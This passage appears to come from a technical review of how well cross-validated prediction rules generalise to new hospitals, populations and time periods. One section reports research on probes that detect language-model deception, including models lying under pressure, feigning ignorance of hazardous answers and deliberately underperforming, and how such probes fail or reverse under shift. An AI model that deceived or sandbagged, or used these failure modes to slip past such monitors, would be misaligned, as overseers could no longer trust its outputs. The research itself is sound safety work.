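A more recent review, *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025), found 572 studies of machine-learning models that warn of deterioration in intensive care. Of these, 84 tested a model at a hospital that had supplied none of the data used to develop it. At the new hospital, the AUC was 0.037 lower on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The changes ranged from a fall of 0.39 to a rise of 0.14, much more variation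 than chance would produce. Seventy of the 84 studies used one or both of two American databases, so the review may understate how much performance varies around the world.

The AUC can also understate how much performance drops. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, cited by Rockenschaub and colleagues, the AUC fell only mildly at a new hospital. The organisers also scored how useful the warnings were, counting those that came between 12 hours before and 3 hours after sepsis began. On that measure, the predictions at the new hospital were worse than making none.

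Some models perform almost as well in a new setting as in cross-validation. In *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care*, researchers fitted rules to the records of 6,452 patients from three Dutch mental health organisations. AUCs were between 0.77 and 0.80, both in cross-validation and when the researchers applied each rule to the other organisations. All three organisations provided the same type of care in the same country, which probably helped. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis*, a review, found only four studies with external tests. Accuracy fell by just 2.3 percentage points in one of these studies, but balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% to 59.3% in another.

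Reviews that compare different models can understate the loss in performance. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* reports a pooled AUC of 0.839 in internal tests and 0.830 in external ones, but the first figure comes from 25 studies and the second from eight. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.86 both for all studies and for those that tested a model on other places or later periods. Researchers may be more likely to test good models elsewhere. A review can measure the loss only by comparing the same models across settings, as Siontis and Rockenschaub did.

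For most models, nobody can yet measure how much performance varies from one setting to another. Of the 110 models in *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, researchers had tested only one on independent outside data. Its AUC was 0.59 in one group and 0.52 in the other.

### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known warning about cross-validation from psychiatry. It used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia to predict which of the 1,513 patients with known outcomes would be in remission after four weeks. Two trials enrolled adults with chronic illness, and the others enrolled adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers.

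The measure of success was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a rule predicts correctly. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to fit the rule | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
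| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, with the rule fitted to the other four | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The paper's abstract reports "high accuracy" within the trial used to develop a rule and results no better than chance elsewhere. Only the 0.72 fits the first description, and it was calculated without any validation. Performance fell to 0.60 in cross-validation, which exposed overfitting, and to 0.54 in another trial. Two-thirds of the total fall was therefore already visible in cross-validation.

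The rules had little accuracy to lose, since cross-validated accuracy was 0.60, only 0.10 above chance, and two of the five rules did not clearly beat guessing. Even 0.60 may be slightly too high, because Chekroud and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the best of 400 settings and then took that setting's accuracy from the same folds.

They suggested that the rules may have done poorly in other trials because the patients were too different, the trials lacked the right data or enough of it, or outcomes depend heavily on context. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*. The rules had 217 features and at most 1,414 patients to learn from, and many of the features were probably useless.

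To test this idea, they pooled 18 trials of two antipsychotics and drew both the training and the test patients at random from the pool, so that the two groups would not differ systematically. With 33 features, mainly ratings of individual symptoms, Chekroud and colleagues' main method reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.58. Adding 184 columns of random noise lowered it to 0.54, the same figure Chekroud and colleagues had found between trials. Too many features can therefore explain the poor results without any change of population.

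Hieronymus and colleagues then combined five machine-learning methods and left out each of the 18 trials in turn. In 16 of them, accuracy was within the 95% range expected for random samples of the same size. Even if the trials did not differ, two or more would fall outside that range more than one time in five. However, with 250 patients, balanced accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.04 from chance alone, so moderate differences between trials could easily go unnoticed. On three further trials not used in the fitting, accuracy was 0.68, slightly better than in the original pool. Those trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, which may have made prediction easier.

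The five trials still give good reason not to trust a rule's accuracy on the sample used to derive it, but they are much weaker evidence that a rule with a good cross-validation score will fail elsewhere.

### Separating the causes of a fall

When a rule does worse in a new setting, overfitting may be part of the reason, even if the researchers used cross-validation. They may have tried many algorithms and reported the best score, which is probably partly due to luck. Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the algorithm with the best internal result in each study, so some of the average loss of 0.037 probably comes from this selection. The one-sided results of Siontis and colleagues also suggest that the original figures were too high, because changes in the mix of patients alone should sometimes raise the AUC.

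Overfitting explains the average fall in performance better than it explains the variation between settings. A published rule has the same weights wherever anyone tests it, so overfitting can hardly explain why CRUSADE had an AUC of 0.81 in one validation and 0.60 in another.

As in the earlier example of a clinic that sees only older patients, a narrower mix of patients can lower the AUC even when every predicted risk is correct. Analysts can estimate this effect by using the predicted risks in the new setting to calculate what the AUC would be if those risks were correct. Suppose a rule gives one third of patients a 10% risk, one third 30% and one third 50%. If these risks are correct, the AUC is 0.71. At a hospital where 80% of patients are in the middle group and 10% are in each of the others, the AUC would be 0.59 if the risks were still correct. If the actual AUC there is 0.55, the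 narrower mix accounts for 0.12 of the 0.16 fall, and something else accounts for the remaining 0.04.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues lacked the individual records needed for this calculation, but they cite an earlier study that separated the causes, the one mentioned above in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. It tested models from the same registry on patients from randomised trials, who tend to be more alike than patients in ordinary care. The narrower mix of patients accounted for about half of the fall. In a hospital with a similarly narrow mix, the model would still distinguish less well between patients, but refitting it could not recover that half of the loss.

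Another way to allow for the mix is to fit a second rule to patients from the new setting. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend reporting its performance as a rough upper limit on what any rule could achieve there. Coutts, Mena and colleagues provide the figures for such a comparison in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025). They fitted one rule for predicting remission after three months to 594 people with established schizophrenia and another to 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, then applied each rule to the other group.

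| Patients tested | Balanced accuracy of the rule fitted to the same group, in cross-validation | Balanced accuracy of the rule fitted to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Established schizophrenia | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| First episode | 62.4% | 63.5% |

The first rule's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 63.5% in first-episode patients. A rule fitted to those patients did no better on them, so the drop probably occurred because their remissions were harder to predict, not because the first rule transported badly. The first rule was derived from a larger sample, which may have offset some of the accuracy lost in the new setting. The result is still encouraging, because the two groups differed by 15 years in average age and had remission rates of 31% and 68%.

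A rule can look worse in a new setting because the outcome is defined differently, even if the disease and the patients are the same. Part of the Epic sepsis model's drop at Michigan came from a different definition of sepsis. Death is much easier to define than sepsis or kidney injury, so if inconsistent outcome definitions caused most of the loss in intensive care, models that predict death should lose less AUC. Rockenschaub and colleagues found no such advantage (difference in AUC loss 0.003, 95% interval −0.025 to 0.019). This suggests that outcome definitions are not usually the main problem, although hospitals may still measure the features differently.

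Any remaining loss may come from concept shift, but medical studies rarely isolate it. In the study of randomised trials, patient mix explained half of the fall in performance. The other half could include the effects of new treatments, different measurements and leftover overfitting, as well as real changes in how risk factors work.

### Classifiers that read deception from a language model

In one example, from artificial intelligence, researchers can examine the causes more directly. As a language model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers at each of its layers. Researchers fit simple classifiers, called probes, to these numbers to detect when the model is being deceptive.

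Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fitted probes to an 8-billion-parameter language model using 306 true facts, each paired once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. The cross-validated AUC was 1.000. On new scenarios that also paired identical replies with different instructions, the best probe scored 0.992. On role-play scenarios, where the honest and deceptive replies differed, the best score was 0.706. A similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had scored 0.964 on the role-play data, so the size of the loss may depend on the language model as well as on the new situation.

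A probe's performance can vary greatly from one kind of deception to another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested one standard probe on ten datasets, which included lies told under pressure and deliberate underperformance on tests. Its AUC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with a standard deviation of 0.165, three times the typical τ of the cardiovascular models. When the researchers fitted and tested a separate probe within each dataset, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A developer with data on only one kind of deception would therefore nearly always get an almost perfect internal score.

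In some settings, a classifier's signal reverses. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a dataset in which a language model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A standard probe had an AUC of 0.12 on these lies, so it usually gave honest answers a higher deception score than lies. Random errors in the probe's weights or a narrower mix of cases would tend to pull the AUC towards 0.5, but an AUC of 0.12 means that the relation between the probe's score and lying had reversed.

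In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a probe to role-play data to detect deception from a language model's internal activity. Its AUC on three new datasets was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606, whereas probes fitted to those datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95 in cross-validation. The model's internal activity therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in the new situations, but the original probe relied on the wrong parts of it.

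Weights fitted only to the role-play data could have worked better in the new situations if they had been applied to different features. Yoo and Skapars summarised the internal activity as 100 features and used labelled examples from the new situations to find small sets, usually of 8 to 15 features, that worked well there. This raised the AUC by 0.22 on the second dataset and by 0.23 on the third, so the selected features had much the same relation to deception in the old and new situations. When a language model instead chose the features from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, without seeing any of the new data, the AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the second dataset but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on the third.

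## Whether the model that wins cross-validation also wins elsewhere

Like Stone, analysts use cross-validation to choose between models as well as to estimate their error. Cross-validation can still pick the best model for a new population or later period even if its error estimates are wrong there. If every candidate loses ten points of accuracy at a new hospital, the cross-validated accuracies are all ten points too high, but the model that scored best is still the most accurate.

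Data from P alone cannot guarantee that the ranking will hold in Q, for the same reason that they cannot guarantee the score. How often it holds has to be measured, and most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where researchers can test hundreds of models on the same two populations. They usually score models on a single held-out test set from P, which serves the same purpose as cross-validation when data are plentiful.

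### Rebuilt test sets

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, closely following the original procedures. Classifiers did substantially worse on the new photographs than on the old ones, although people did about equally well on both. Yet the classifiers that scored best on the old test sets mostly scored best on the new ones too.

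*Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) tested one possible explanation for the drop, that researchers had tuned their models to the old test sets through years of reuse. It used SQuAD, a benchmark in which models answer questions about Wikipedia articles, and found no sign of such overfitting on a new test set built in the same way. On three other kinds of text, scores fell by large and fairly uniform amounts, and the models often kept the same ranking.

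### A straight line between old and new accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in many other shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of populations they did the following:

1. Train many models on data from P, varying the method, the settings and the amount of data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out cases from P and on cases from Q.
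3. Convert each accuracy to a probit, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2.
4. Plot the models and fit a straight line:

probit(accuracy in Q) = a + b · probit(accuracy in P).

The conversion helps because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages can hold only over a limited range.

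The offset, a, raises or lowers every model's accuracy in Q by the same amount on the probit scale. The slope, b, is the share of an improvement in P that carries over to Q on that scale. With a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy in P has 78% in Q, and one with 95% has 87%. Both do much worse in Q, but the better model stays ahead. If the slope were zero, improvements in P would not change accuracy in Q, and if it were negative, they would reduce it. Whether the ranking in P holds in Q therefore depends on the slope and on how closely the models follow the line, which R² measures.

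| Change from P to Q | R² of the line |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.995 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.88 |
| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise added | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, simple methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as neural networks. Varying the training set from 1% to 80% of the data moved models along that line. Under shifts like these, training on more data from P therefore also improves performance in Q.

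*Data Curation Matters* (2025) points out that someone who knows the slope and offset can predict a new model's accuracy in Q from its accuracy in P. But estimating the slope and offset requires outcomes from Q for the earlier models, which an analyst with data only from P does not have.

Even a line that fits very well can't reliably rank models with similar accuracy. Suppose R² is 0.99 and the models' probits in Q have a standard deviation of 0.5. Models then scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is 0.9 percentage points near 90% accuracy. If the line predicts that one model will be half a point more accurate than another, the order will be wrong about one time in three. With a predicted lead of three points, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

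### When the ranking reverses

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the line appears. Two equally common classes have features that scatter normally around opposite centres. In Q, the distance between the centres is α times as large, the noise is γ times as large, and the centres also move in a random direction. For any linear rule fitted to P,

probit(accuracy in Q) ≈ (α/γ) · probit(accuracy in P).

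With thousands of features, the random movement hardly matters, because a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the rule's weights. The result therefore assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the models rely on.

That assumption fails when models rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in P but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and the camels stand on sand.

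Suppose a classifier uses two measurements, one of the animal's shape and one of the background. In P, each averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent noise of variance 1. The classifier adds the shape measurement to w times the background measurement and predicts a cow if the total is positive.

| Weight on background (w) | Accuracy in P | Q: both signals 30% weaker | Q: background half as informative | Q: background uninformative | Q: background reversed |
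|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 76% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 83% | 87% | 81% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 84% | 86% | 76% | 50% |

Cross-validation would favour a weight of 1. That weight is still the best of the three if both signals weaken equally, and it loses only about a point if the background becomes half as informative. If the background stops being informative, the ranking reverses. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* similarly derives that the line disappears when non-causal correlations reverse in Q or become weak enough relative to the noise.

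*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports a case like the fourth of these populations. Its models learn which of two responses people prefer. Adding examples of ties to the training data made the models rely less on shortcuts, which lowered accuracy in P from 86.0% to 84.2% but raised it from 71.0% to 81.1% where the shortcuts carried no information. An analyst choosing by the score from P would have picked the model trained without ties, which was less accurate in the second setting.

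Noisy data can have the same effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noise combined with many irrelevant features can make accuracy in P and accuracy in Q negatively correlated. They also proved that a linear classifier's error in Q must be large under certain conditions.

Analysts need not drop every feature that might change. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in intensive care with models trained on weekday admissions and tested on weekend admissions. Doctors order tests differently on weekends, so many analysts would leave out which tests doctors ordered and when. The model trained with this information did better, both in general and after the shift to weekend admissions.

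### Equal scores and unequal results

Cross-validation gives no reason to prefer one of two models with the same score, but the choice can matter. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google reported that models with equal test scores can behave very differently under stress tests, which check how a model handles particular changes in its inputs. Some of these models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The researchers called the problem underspecification because the training data and the test score do not determine which of many equally good models the analyst gets.

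The clearest example in Miller and colleagues' experiments is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Models detect tumours in small patches of tissue, and the final test uses images from a hospital that supplied no training data and stains its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on held-out images from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

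The variation remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, so chance differences between runs do not fully explain it. Training on randomly altered copies of the images greatly reduced the variation but did not remove it. Images from the same hospital also resemble one another, so the test may contain much less independent information than its size suggests.

### Whether the benchmarks are too kind

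On most benchmarks, models that score higher in P also score higher after the shift, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". This is unexpected if models rely on shortcuts, correlations that hold in P but may fail elsewhere, because good scores in P should then be misleading. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute the pattern to the benchmarks. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still show the pattern, so they probably don't contain such shifts. The paper recommends building tests around events that disrupt old correlations, such as a pandemic.

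This weakens the case for trusting rankings, because a line across shifts that leave shortcuts intact doesn't show what happens under shifts that break them. But several of the benchmarks use real changes of hospital, camera or region. If few of these reverse the ranking, reversals may be uncommon in practice too. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the places where people use prediction rules, so how often rankings reverse is still unknown.

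Models that are more accurate in P can be more accurate over Q as a whole but less accurate on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, accuracy in P and accuracy in Q had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for the images in Q that would make this correlation as low as possible, and found a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, in which it was −0.60.

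There are good reasons to think this result is not just a product of the search, even though a search for negative correlations will tend to find some. The researchers used different models to run the search and to measure the final correlation. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and choosing the images that models most often got wrong produced a correlation near zero, not a negative one. The size of the problem varied widely, however. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

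A hospital would struggle to use this finding, because the search requires outcomes from Q and the selected patients differed little from patients overall. For example, one category of pleural condition (affecting the lining of the lungs) appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all X-rays. The finding is more useful as a reason to compare models separately on important patient groups once outcomes are available.

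### Choosing among methods designed for new domains

Researchers have designed many training methods to produce models that work in new domains, meaning new sources or styles of data. Plain training minimises the average error over the training data. Invariant risk minimisation, a well-known alternative, tries to learn features for which the same linear classifier is best in every training domain, in the hope that it will also be best in a new one.

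*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain training with eight domain generalization methods on seven collections of images. The study held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 neural networks in all. It also compared three ways of choosing the settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | Average accuracy in the new domain, plain training | Average accuracy in the new domain, best special method |
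|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Labelled cases from the new domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No special method beat plain training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, but some had not explained how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data to choose them. Plain training also did better here than in earlier work because the networks were larger and the tuning more careful.

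The special methods sometimes produced a good model that the researchers could not identify using data from the training domains. In one collection of coloured handwritten digits, colour helps to predict the label, but the relation between colour and label differs between domains. When the researchers chose settings on held-out cases from the training domains, invariant risk minimisation had an accuracy of 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. When they used labelled cases from the new domain, the accuracies were 70.2% and 58.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it comes with a way of choosing its settings.

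Choosing models by their performance on left-out domains produced worse models than choosing them by ordinary held-out cases. Most of the difference comes from the coloured digits, where the accuracy of plain training fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. Without that collection, plain training averages 69.5% when chosen by held-out cases and 68.7% when chosen by left-out domains. Several of the other collections have only four domains, so with one reserved for the final test and another left out for validation, each trial model learned from two. Leave-one-group-out cross-validation can still give a fairer estimate of performance in a new group, even if it is a poor way to choose settings when there are so few groups.

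Later work has qualified the result. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) recommends changing the usual pretraining, in which networks first learn from another set of labelled images, and testing on several domains instead of one. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that special methods help most when the shortcut is simple and changes a lot, as colour does, and less when the differences are subtle and involve many features. In its version of the coloured digits, plain training on 500 images was 13 points less accurate than training on images without colour. With 2,000 images the gap was 3 points, so special methods could improve accuracy very little.

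A handful of labelled cases may not be enough to choose settings well. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most of the data sets had only two validation images from each rare group, such as images in which the usual shortcut is absent. Validation scores greatly overestimated test performance and were sometimes highest for the wrong settings. With only two images from a group, a model that is right half the time on such images has a 25% chance of classifying both correctly, so at least one of 20 such independent models almost certainly will.

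### A graded series of shifts in engineering

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested how far tuning on data from P helps as the shift becomes more severe. They used 12 methods that give a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, and seven public data sets. Each method faced three kinds of test:

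- In distribution, the test cases are a random part of the source data.
- Under soft shift, they come mostly from one end of a range, such as hotter days, but still overlap with the training cases.
- Under hard shift, five data sets require extrapolation, for example from concrete up to 28 days old to older concrete. The other two involve a new type of engine fault and an air sensor's first winter.

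The researchers chose all settings on source data alone. Their score adds the width of each interval to a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, so lower is better. Across eight methods, seven data sets and five random splits, they compared how much tuning improved the score on the source validation data with how much it improved the score on the test data.

| Test | Correlation between improvement in validation and in the test | How often the tuned settings beat the defaults |
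|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, tuning on source data was on average no better than leaving the settings alone, but the effect varied widely. For one method, tuning made the score 419% worse on a data set about ship engines and 60% better on one about heating buildings. The correlation is modest even without a shift, probably because many settings perform almost equally well. The 280 comparisons come from only seven data sets, so the exact figures could be quite different in other engineering problems.

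These results concern intervals, but the accuracy of point predictions also differed under shift. A neural network that predicts quantiles and NGBoost, a method based on decision trees, both had an average error of 5% of the outcome's range in distribution. Under hard shift, the network's average error rose to 39% and NGBoost's to 19%.

The methods diverge because they rest on different assumptions about what happens beyond the data. Decision trees predict a constant beyond the range of the training data, while neural networks tend to continue a trend. In the heating data, the training buildings had glazing ratios of up to 25%. At 40%, the true average heating load was 25.4 kWh per square metre. Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the same as at 25%, and a group of neural networks predicted 24.5. Continuing the trend worked well there, but it can fail badly where the true relation levels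 off. Scores from buildings with less glazing could not have shown which assumption was right.

### Using the ranking

A cross-validated ranking is most trustworthy when Q is a new sample of nearly the same task, as with the rebuilt test sets, or when the shift weakens all the useful features to a similar degree. An analyst can then expect a clearly better model to stay ahead, but should treat models within about a point of each other as tied. If only the mix of features changes and the two populations overlap, the ranking is still useful, and importance weights can correct it when the models make errors at different feature values.

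When models may be using shortcuts, a small lead in cross-validation is weak evidence that a model will also do better elsewhere, and may even count against it. It makes sense to accept a slightly lower score from a model that relies less on features that are likely to change, such as a scanner's settings or a photograph's background. Where the rule must extrapolate, knowledge of the underlying process is a better guide than the score. An engineer who knows that concrete keeps gaining strength after 28 days has good reason to reject a model that predicts no further change, however well it did in cross-validation.

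If the analyst has outcomes for even a few cases from Q, they can use them to compare the leading candidates. Suppose two models tie in cross-validation, but their true accuracies in Q are 90% and 70%, a difference well within the range found on Camelyon17. If the models make errors independently, the better one will score higher on a test of 50 cases from Q more than 99% of the time. If the true accuracies are 90% and 88%, the same test will be little better than choosing at random, but choosing the wrong model will lower accuracy by only two percentage points.

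## Whether past periods show how a rule will do in later ones

A hospital can compare two models on 50 of its own patients, but not on next year's patients. Every test over time uses past periods in place of the future, so it is informative only if later changes resemble earlier ones. Such tests are still much better than random folds, which can hide changes already in the data.

### Testing forwards in time

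Cross-validation with random folds can fit a rule to data that would not have been available when the rule was used. Suppose a hospital's complication rate fell by one percentage point a year, from 10% of patients in 2015 to 5% in 2020. A rule with a separate term for each year will do very well in cross-validation, because when a patient from 2018 is held out, most other patients from 2018 are in the data used for fitting. An analyst at the end of 2017 would have had no patients from 2018 and would have needed a substitute for the missing term, such as the average of the previous three years.

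| Year | Actual rate | Prediction with random folds | Prediction from the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| 2019 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| 2020 | 5% | 5% | 7% |

The rule looks perfectly calibrated in cross-validation, but in the forward tests its predictions are two percentage points too high every year. For 2021 it would predict 6%. If the rate keeps falling, that will be two points too high, as in the forward tests, but if the rate stays at 5%, it will be only one point too high.

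The main designs for testing forwards differ in how many tests they provide and how much old data they keep. With six years of data, an analyst could use any of these:

| Design | Years for fitting | Years for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Single split by date | 2015–2018 | 2019–2020 |
| Rolling origin, fixed window | 2015–2017, then 2016–2018, then 2017–2019 | 2018, then 2019, then 2020 |
| Rolling origin, growing window | 2015–2017, then 2015–2018, then 2015–2019 | 2018, then 2019, then 2020 |
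| Growing window with a one-year gap | 2015–2016, then 2015–2017, then 2015–2018 | 2018, then 2019, then 2020 |

Splitting past data at a single date shows how a rule's performance held up over only one period of change. *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* describes an English model that was well calibrated for the patients used to develop it, all from before 2010, but badly miscalibrated for later patients. Adding a term for the time trend improved calibration substantially.

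Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from several starting points, so it can also show whether performance is getting steadily worse or just varies from year to year. Keevers recommends it for time series in place of random folds. A fixed window drops old cases that may no longer be relevant, while a growing window keeps them to get a larger sample.

The gap is necessary when outcomes take time to observe. If a rule predicts heart failure within five years, the outcomes of patients assessed in 1999 are not fully known until 2004. A test that fits the rule to those patients and applies it to patients from 2001 uses information that no doctor had in 2001.

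### Risk models tested year by year

In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) used the records of about 1.1 million English patients to predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years. They compared three established statistical models, three random forests that used the same features, and BEHRT, a neural network that processes a patient's medical history in chronological order. In five-fold cross-validation, BEHRT had an AUC of 0.954 for heart failure, compared with 0.897 for the best other model.

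They then fitted the models to patients assessed in 2000 or earlier and tested them on patients from each year up to 2010. Every model's AUC fell in later test years, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. Because the models were fixed, overfitting cannot explain the continuing decline. BEHRT and the random forests lost more AUC than the statistical models, although BEHRT stayed the most accurate.

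Calibration worsened too, most of all for heart failure, the only one of the three conditions whose frequency changed substantially. The distributions of the features changed little, except for blood pressure and smoking. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that concept shift caused much of the loss in performance, but they inferred this by elimination. They also excluded patients who left the records within five years without developing the condition, which removed about two-thirds of those eligible for the heart-failure analysis. If the share who left varied from year to year, this exclusion could have caused some of the apparent change in frequency.

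A model's discrimination can hold steady over time while its risk estimates become less accurate. Van Calster and colleagues describe models that predicted kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals. Researchers fitted the models to patients from 2003 and tested them on patients up to 2012. The AUC stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the frequency of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Patients were also getting older and more often had a history of cancer or diabetes, which probably raised the predicted risks.

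Li and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, with a five-year gap between the fitting and test data. They fitted the first models to patients from before 2000 and tested them on patients from 2005–2006, then moved both dates forward a year at a time, keeping the earlier patients in the fitting data. With this updating, the AUC changed by less than 2% over the period, but calibration hardly improved.

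They conclude that updating can correct for concept shift but not for a change in how common the outcome is. That seems too general, because a model refitted to sufficiently recent patients would also reflect the new frequency. Here the newest patients used for fitting came from at least five years before the test, and the growing window kept all the older ones. The delay before outcomes are known is a more likely obstacle, and it affects the test as well as the model. Nobody could complete the test on patients from 2005–2006 until 2011.

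### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, the earlier example of concept shift, began publishing its estimates in 2008. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, by Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, describes the system. Its developers compared 50 million common searches with official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. They fitted the model to data from September 2003 to March 2007 and validated it on data up to May 2008.

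*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that the model's flu estimates correlated about as well with the official figures in the held-out season as in the seasons used for fitting, which suggested that the model was not overfitted. But all of these seasons had ordinary winter flu, so the test could not show how the model would do in a different kind of outbreak.

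The 2009 flu pandemic began in spring, and people searched less than expected for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. Searches about complications and their symptoms made up 48% of the search volume in the Google Flu Trends model. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found that the model detected only 3% of the illness above the normal level during the first wave. Its weekly estimates were far too low, but their correlation with the official figures was again high (R² = 0.91) because they rose and fell at the right times.

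Google revised the model using data from the first months of the pandemic. The new version tracked the autumn wave well nationally but overestimated the 2012–2013 epidemic by a factor of 2.7. Google had not disclosed the search terms, so Olson and colleagues could only suggest causes, such as news coverage changing what people searched for. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, reports that Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

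Regular correction would have prevented much of the error in Google Flu Trends. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, adjusted each estimate using the model's estimates and the official figures from the previous three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012–2013. The correction was possible because official flu figures arrive within a week or two. A rule that predicts five-year risk can't be corrected as quickly, because its predictions can't be fully checked until five years have passed.

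### Weighting recent tests more heavily

Rolling-origin evaluation produces a series of scores, and the analyst has to decide how much weight to give the older ones. Analysts usually weight them all equally. Baranovski examined this choice in November 2026 for analysts who use the scores to select a type of model. In his procedure, for each fold, the analyst fits every candidate to h consecutive periods and tests it on the next m periods. The analyst then picks the candidate with the lowest weighted average loss, refits it to the latest h periods and uses it in a future period.

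Baranovski proves an upper limit on the excess loss, meaning how much worse the selected candidate will do in the future period than the best candidate available. The limit treats each candidate as if the analyst had unlimited data for the final fit, so it covers only mistakes in choosing. If every period has B cases and fold k has weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1, the result has the form

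excess loss ≤ Σ wₖ·Dₖ + C·√(Σ wₖ² / B),

with high probability. Dₖ covers drift, which is how far the data in fold k may differ from the data in the future period, along with the error from fitting candidates to a limited sample. C depends on the range of the loss, the number of candidates and the level of confidence.

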